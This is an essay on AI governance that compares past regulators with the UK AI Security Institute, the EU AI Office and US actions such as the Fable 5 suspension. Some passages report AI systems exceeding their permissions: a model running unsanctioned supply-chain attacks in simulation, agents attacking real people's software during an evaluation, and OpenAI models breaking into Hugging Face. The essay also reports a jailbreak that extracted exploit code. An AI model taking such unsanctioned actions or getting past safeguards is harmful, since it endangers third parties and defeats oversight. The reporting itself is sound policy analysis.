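The FDA's drug-review deadlines are harder to defend. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined new drugs approved since 1950. They found that approvals had begun to bunch in the two months before the deadline, and compared the drugs approved in those months with drugs approved at other times.

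| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high |
| A new warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times as high |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high |

The first figure is very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn, and the researchers' range was 1.3 to 27.8 times. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the main results did not hold after the staff corrected them. Carpenter and colleagues defended their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), a larger analysis by Carpenter and three others, again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

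Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the drugs' later problems, because the comparison group included drugs that took even longer to review and missed their deadline. If slow reviews led to more trouble only because the drugs were difficult, those should have done at least as badly. It is more likely that reviewers ran out of time to discuss their last doubts. The deadline did not force them to approve the drug, since they could also have met it by refusing, though they would have had to defend a refusal too.

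Fees may still have done more good than harm, because delays in approving drugs can also kill people. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee laws had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It put the loss from drugs approved under those laws and later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years. That figure leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with serious side effects, so the total harm could be higher.

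The FDA's independence can fail in other ways. In a government survey of its drug reviewers published in 2003, 18 per cent said they had felt pressure to approve or recommend a drug despite their reservations. In 2021 senior officials approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although the agency's own statisticians and nearly all its outside advisers considered the evidence inadequate. Two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and the manufacturer, Biogen, in one year, and found that the agency had not properly recorded many of them. The FDA had the expertise and power to refuse the drug, but officials who had worked very closely with the company overruled the agency's own experts.

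### Expertise, power and a reason to use them

The five questions bring out differences among the four regulators that the word "close" hides.

| Question | AEC | Japan's NISA | FAA and the 737 MAX | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the expertise? | The AEC's own laboratories and advisers, as well as companies | Mainly the utilities | Mainly Boeing | The FDA's reviewers and the companies |
| How did it reach officials? | Applications, research and subsidised projects | Private talks, often through the utilities' association | Boeing employees who acted for the FAA | Trial data, applications and meetings |
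| Could the regulator refuse? | Yes, but it wanted plants built | Yes, but it relied on voluntary action | Yes, but it delegated most approvals | Yes, and it often does |
| Did it also promote the industry? | Yes, by law | Yes, through its ministry | Not formally since 1996 | No, but it has deadlines to meet |
| Who watched both sides? | A congressional committee that wanted faster growth, and later courts and critics | Hardly anyone with enough information | A Congress that favoured delegation | Congress, doctors, scientists, patients and journalists |

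The FDA has been in constant contact with drug companies and has still refused many of their products, so close ties alone do not predict failure. A more careful theory is that close ties are dangerous when the regulator lacks its own experts and the power to refuse. This theory fits the certification of the 737 MAX. It also fits NISA fairly well, although NISA had legal powers that it failed to use.

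A lack of capacity does not explain the AEC's record, since the agency had some of the world's best nuclear scientists and could have refused any licence. Nor does it explain why the FAA kept the 737 MAX flying after its own analysts had estimated the danger. Both agencies needed a stronger reason to act on what their experts told them. Carpenter's evidence suggests that FDA officials have such a reason, because approving a dangerous drug would damage a reputation they value.

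Removing a regulator's duty to promote the industry helps, but pressure to decide quickly can do similar harm. The NRC had no promotional duty before Three Mile Island and was still absorbed in licensing, and FDA reviewers seem to have made worse decisions as deadlines approached. An AI regulator will face the same pressure, since a developer can lose its lead if it is delayed by a few months. It therefore matters a great deal what happens when the regulator is late. A drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline, whereas OpenAI's plan for CAISI would let a developer release its model anyway.

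### What four cases can support

These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they are a poor sample. Company employees had helped certify American aircraft for decades before the MAX, and flying became very safe over that time. Between 2010 and 2024, no accident on a large US airline's passenger flight killed more than one person. French officials and nuclear companies also worked closely together for decades without an accident on Fukushima's scale. Anyone who studied only disasters would find close ties behind most of them, partly because close ties are common throughout regulation.

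Christopher Carrigan makes a related objection in *Captured by Disaster?*, a chapter in the book that Carpenter and Moss edited. Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, which both collected revenue from offshore oil and regulated its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people concluded that the industry had captured the agency. Carrigan argued that the agency had largely done what politicians and the public wanted before the spill, when they wanted more oil. Political and public demand could also explain the AEC's behaviour, and perhaps the FAA's enthusiasm for delegation.

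Larger comparisons give some support to separating roles. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) used the Bush administration's ratings of federal programmes and found that regulators with conflicting duties tended to perform worse than others. But White House budget officials produced those ratings, and a regulator can score well for management without preventing accidents.

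The four regulators also differed in too many ways to isolate one cause. The FDA, more than any of the others, has an accepted way to test products on people before their general release. A randomised trial gives reviewers a result they can check and defend in public. Evaluators of frontier AI have nothing as reliable, so a government could copy the FDA's staffing and legal powers and still get much less protection.

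Comparisons within a single case are more persuasive because they hold more constant. Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi had the same regulator and faced the same tsunami, so comparing them suggests that the company's caution mattered. Drugs approved just before a deadline went through the same agency as other drugs, so comparing them suggests that the reviewers' time mattered. Neither factor depends only on how close the regulator is to the industry.

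## Whether governments can build their own expertise: the UK and the EU

The FDA has its own scientists and the power to keep a drug off the market. For frontier AI, Britain started with the expertise and the European Union with the legal power. The UK AI Security Institute employs specialists who test models before release, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or change one. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can legally require companies to do both, but it had to recruit its specialists while the law was already taking effect.

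### From a taskforce to a testing institute

The British government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, later reported that the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived that June. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

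The AI Security Institute hired 23 researchers in the four months to February 2024 and had more than 30 by May, according to its progress reports. DSIT, the science department that houses the institute, said in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models.

The institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October 2026 budget would add £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the 2025 rate. The institute may need the money for testing as well as salaries. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), it warned in July that the most informative tests may be expensive.

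DSIT promotes AI as well as testing it. It runs the government's plan for AI-led growth and a unit with up to £500 million to build up British AI. This conflict of interest has mattered little so far, because the institute cannot block a model. It would matter more if Parliament gave the institute that power while leaving it inside DSIT.

The companies are also becoming funders. The budget set aside £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would together provide up to £200 million in resources for it. If both sides contribute in full, the companies will provide twice as much as the government to a public laboratory whose work may concern their own models.

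### Access that others can interrupt

The institute gets access to models through voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Caputo (2025) noted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the government had promised a frontier AI bill for 2025, but in November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to require access.

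In return, companies learn about weaknesses in their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and a developer would usually rather hear about one from British officials than from an attacker.

The most serious interruption to the institute's access so far came from the US government. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Its staff still had their expertise during that time, but no new models to apply it to. A British law requiring access would at least have given American companies a legal reason to refuse the White House's request, though it might not have solved the problem, since the companies would have faced contradictory demands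 from two governments.

Dependence on goodwill could also make the institute reluctant to criticise, though one case suggests otherwise. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether the model would attack targets without permission. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nobody was harmed. OpenAI let the institute test its next model about six weeks later, so the institute did not lose access over this criticism. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever withheld a finding.

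During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents run by the institute took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, tightened its security and later examined why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through other people's software. A government that builds its own expertise in dangerous capabilities also becomes responsible for containing them, and someone outside the institute should check that the institute does so.

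### What the institute found in December 2026

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) illustrates what a state body can now find out. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network in which models practise attacks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but this one had no planted way in and followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network.

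| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both successful models did original security research. They came up with theories about how the network might be vulnerable, tested them, and wrote or fixed the software they needed along the way. This was the first time the institute had watched models work like this in one of its ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

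As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore shows what could happen if somebody defeated the safeguards or stole the model, but not that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

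### What Britain could do with the result

The institute's best use of the result was to warn people who run networks. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, and its warning was more credible because the government had measured the danger itself. British officials were already using frontier models to defend public bodies, according to the government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*, which cites the institute's evaluations. The institute can also reach ministers quickly. An August 2026 job advert for the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* promises "direct lines to No. 10".

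The result had much less effect on the model. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it within about a week, and the results became public on 1 December. OpenAI had already given the model its own highest cyber rating, "Critical", so the test confirmed what the company had said. If the institute had disagreed, or judged the safeguards too weak for such a capable model, it could have told OpenAI, ministers and eventually the public, but it could not have delayed the release.

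### What the EU can order

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, the powers that the British institute lacks. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also have a model taken off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

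Unlike a new drug, which needs FDA approval before it can be sold, a model can go on sale in Europe unless the Commission steps in. If the AI Office is short of staff or slow to notice a problem, the developer benefits from the delay.

The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed parts of the AI Act but did not change the dates for frontier models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new timetable for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

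| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Early in 2025, Caputo doubted that this threshold would work for long, because developers were starting to improve models by giving them more computing power while they answered, which a count of training calculations may miss. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, but that requires officials who can judge them,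 and Caputo wondered how the AI Office would do so much with its scarce resources.

### Industry's part in the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers only in general terms, so the AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice to make them specific. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

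Model developers had an advantage because the chairs met them in separate workshops. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that everyone else had far less opportunity to influence the text. The chairs held the workshops because only the developers could explain how they test models and what a rule would require them to change. But outsiders could not easily check those explanations, which is the problem of expertise rents.

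The developers did not get everything they wanted. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to assessing systemic risks, giving the AI Office a report on each model and, in many cases, bringing in outside evaluators. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as short as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. They may have signed because the code is reasonable or because it requires little beyond what they already did, and this will become clear only when the code is enforced.

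### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests marked a change in tone, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on other firms' models, and for whistleblowers.

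These channels matter because the EU has been slow to hear about problems. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The incident shows that the right to demand information is of limited use to officials who do not know that a problem has occurred. It is not evidence of how well the AI Office would use its enforcement powers, which had not yet begun.

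By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any frontier model. Four months is too short to conclude that it never will. But asking for documents is the easiest of its powers to use. To order a company to withdraw a model, officials would need technical evidence that could survive a court challenge. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff.

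The unit can get outside help, because the Act lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission also offered about €9 million in contracts for technical work on AI safety. The 36 officials are therefore partly supervisors of contractors, who may be as hard to check as the developers. National regulators can offer little support, because the Act makes the Commission responsible for general-purpose models. Many regulators were not ready for their own tasks either. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point.

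### Recruiting against industry salaries

Both governments had to make exceptions to their usual pay rules or accept that many specialists would not apply. In 2025, the British institute's adverts offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance". In the top band, the allowance was larger than the salary. Anthropic's American adverts for research engineers that year typically started at around $300,000, excluding shares.

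Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge the institute effective at bringing technical talent into government. Its leaders gave up more lucrative options. According to the institute, Jade Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI, while Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Such people probably joined for early access to models and a chance to influence the government. If so, losing that access would hurt recruitment as well as testing.

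In 2024 the AI Office advertised for technology specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay starts at roughly €4,000 a month. At the Commission, such contracts normally last at most six years. Applicants must also normally be EU citizens, which rules out most of the people working at the British institute and the American laboratories. The six-year limit is an odd choice for a body that needs to build up knowledge. Evans and Rauch associated good bureaucracies with long careers, but the AI Office would have to replace some of its specialists even if no company tried to hire them.

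There is much less evidence on whether the experts stay. The British institute has more than tripled its technical staff since May 2024, but a team can grow quickly while losing its best people. Leung has stayed more than two years since becoming its chief technology officer, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion to vice-chair in September. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, though he said he would give the money to charity. These are individual cases, and a useful record would show how many technical staff leave each year, how long they stayed, and which employers they joined.

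Financial regulation offers a partial comparison. Congressional auditors found that about a third of the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission left between 1998 and 2000, when law firms and banks paid far more. Congress allowed the SEC to raise salaries in 2002, and departures fell. The dot-com crash had made private jobs scarcer by then, so higher pay may explain only part of the drop. AI companies are still hiring, and the gap between their pay and the government's is probably wider than the one the SEC faced.

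### Whether capacity should come before rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make the general case for building capacity first. They think that AI could transform society within about ten years, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. Heavy rules written now might be wrong and hard to remove, but a government that waits until the dangers are obvious may have no time left to hire anyone. They therefore want governments to prepare through reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, definitions that officials can update quickly, information-sharing with allies, and the ability to test models before release. They expect this to cost taxpayers money but put almost no burden on companies.

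The earlier illustration of a regulator choosing a safety rule gives them some support, because a regulator with authority but no experts did worse than one that let the firm decide. Giving power to officials who cannot judge what they are told may therefore do harm. But a body with excellent experts and no authority still leaves the decision to the firm, unless it can persuade or embarrass the firm.

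The British institute has helped companies fix vulnerabilities and helped the NCSC warn everyone else, so critics of capacity-building go too far when they say that expertise without power decides nothing. But they are right about the cases that matter most, in which a company disagrees with the testers or stops giving them models. Expertise has not led to power in Britain either. The taskforce began more than three years ago, and its successor still works only when companies invite it.

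Winter and Bullock are not really defending the British arrangement, however, since their list includes authority to gather information and possibly compulsory testing. They would give the institute a legal right to see models and leave until later the question of who may block them. That would be a fairly modest law, and the institute already has the staff to use it. Compulsory testing could sometimes be a burden, because it can delay a release if the testers are busy or want more time.

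Those who want governments to build capacity first would add heavier regulation once the need is clear, but people will disagree about when that is. In December a state body showed that a model already on sale could, without its safeguards, break into a hardened network for the price of a hotel room. Some will conclude that heavier regulation is needed now, while others will point out that the model is sold with safeguards and that nobody was defending the network in the test. A government taking this approach could settle part of the argument by writing down which test results would trigger which powers before anyone knows whose model will produce them.

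## Whether state power over AI firms is competent and restrained: the United States

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models in less than five hours. No law set out what a model had to do before officials could take it off the market, and the decision seems to have come from cabinet secretaries rather than from the government's own AI testers. American officials can exert power over frontier companies more easily than British or European officials can, because most of those companies are American, but they are not clearly better at judging when to use it.

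### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations that used it to defend their software. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, or way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

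Amazon first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, but added that the hacking abilities of every laboratory's models worried him.

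The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were American, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

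Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the following day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

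### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Mythos can find unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into a working attack, so security agencies had reason to care who used it. They had already begun to lose trust in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese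 access* adds that China might have tried to copy the model through distillation, or training another model on its answers.

Officials also said Anthropic had left them no choice. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another blamed the company's "recklessness", Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

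Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that a rule against them would stop all new releases.

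Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but refused harmless coding requests more often. The company also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

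If so, the government's own experts thought well of safeguards the order treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded, and the company has an obvious interest. The comparison with weaker models is better evidence because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. Neither point addresses the worry about who was using Mythos. If that worry was the main reason for the order, the government asked Anthropic to fix the wrong problem, a jailbreak in Fable.

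### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the government had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter relied on a provision in a 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models gave officials a factual basis for worrying that the models might reach such services. But the order covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose,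 and the firm could find no precedent for using the rule that broadly.

A bigger difficulty is that people who use Fable over the internet receive only its answers, not the model. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not give anyone the technology, and that the department has long regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract much of what a model can do. The essay responds that programmers can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export.

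Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and called the legal authority plausible. The rules define "technology" broadly enough that they might cover a model's instructions for a cyberattack. On that theory, the department could restrict those answers, but it could justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch them. The legal case for a full ban therefore depended on how reliable the filters were, which nobody had settled. Rozenshtein also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

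Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later but has not withdrawn its claim that it can impose them.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

The Pentagon had used a different power against Anthropic in March. It wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the two sides could not agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". That label, which the government had never given an American business, also barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

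Anthropic (2026) told the federal appeals court in Washington that it received one written determination on 19 March, sixteen days after the date on it. By then the company had asked the court to suspend the decision.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which led to two court cases with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports one of Lin's more persuasive points, that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. It would hardly have done so if it expected the company to sabotage its software.

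On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, explains how the judges differed. The statute covers people who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that this required no bad intent, so restrictions a supplier announces openly could qualify. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant hostile actors who work by deception.

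Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November.

Like any buyer, the Pentagon was free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy another company's model. But the label also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers. If the majority's reading stands, a company that enforces safety limits in a military contract risks the same treatment, and its competitors have a reason to leave such limits out. Using state power over a firm in this way does not make frontier AI safer.

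### Precaution or arbitrary power

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* includes a reading that favours the government. If officials believed that a jailbreak gave foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, they were right to stop access first and argue about the details later, because a needless suspension would disrupt a company and its customers for a few weeks, whereas an attack could not be undone. The administration let the models return within three weeks, and Anthropic was not the only company it restrained. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks denied any connection between the suspension and Anthropic's earlier disputes.

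Others saw the order as an arbitrary use of power against a company the administration disliked. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" when the administration was willing to loosen other export controls. Within weeks, news also broke that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had offered the government a 5 per cent stake.

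Outsiders can't determine the officials' motives. Officials may have been both sincerely alarmed and too ready to believe the worst of Anthropic. Their procedure is easier to judge. Anthropic got 90 minutes and a letter without details. Precaution can justify acting on incomplete evidence, but officials should then tell the company what the evidence is, have someone independent check it, and say what would end the restriction.

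Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, makes a similar argument and wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models. Some people object that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system already lets one company's unvalidated claims decide public policy, and calls this "the very definition of capture". That stretches the word, because Amazon gained nothing obvious from the shutdown of a company it partly owned, and one decision doesn't show a consistent pattern. But Rasser is right that the government depended on a private company for its information, which it received through a chance remark to the White House and a call to the Treasury.

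### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department already employed people to check claims like Amazon's. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. In June 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's explanation somewhat contradictory, since he promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

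By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its agreements with developers are still voluntary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government, responsible for testing for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The centre therefore looks for faults in American models while also opposing excessive foreign regulation of them. This conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because CAISSI neither licenses models nor pays anyone to build them.

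*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Anthropic offers new research engineers roughly $300,000, and at that rate the centre could employ 33 people if it spent its whole budget on salaries and nothing on computers.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

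Some of the missing resources may now come from industry. When the government let Fable return, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important models, assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for their tests. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it unlocked abilities that other tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when there was no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. But the companies would be helping to define when the government should intervene, and an agency that tests a model on its developer's computers will depend more on that developer.

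### Political control without capture

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was meant to address coordination problems with the Commerce Department and bring the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. By November, the Associated Press reported, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

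Some critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being near the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. The move has some merit, because an expert in the room on 12 June could have told Bessent and Lutnick how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

The testers lose political independence by reporting to the White House, but that does not mean companies control them. The effect on companies depends on what the White House wants. If it wants American models released quickly, it might suppress a finding that would delay one, and the developer would benefit without lobbying for it. If it is feuding with a developer, it might suppress a finding that clears that developer's model. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of Fable's safeguards, and publishing that view in June would have embarrassed the officials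 who had just ordered the suspension.

An agency under political control could be too harsh on one company and too lenient on another in the same month. If its testers repeatedly found dangers and their superiors still let the releases go ahead, that would be evidence of capture. Outsiders cannot check for this pattern while the testers' reports stay unpublished.

Korea's Economic Planning Board also took direction from a president, but it had a stable career staff, power over the budget, and export figures to judge its policies by. CAISI has no permanent director and no comparable measure, so its staff are less able to defend findings the White House dislikes.

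### Three proposals in Congress

In September, Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Members of Congress have put forward three stricter proposals, but none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

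| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for unintended harm that models do to third parties |

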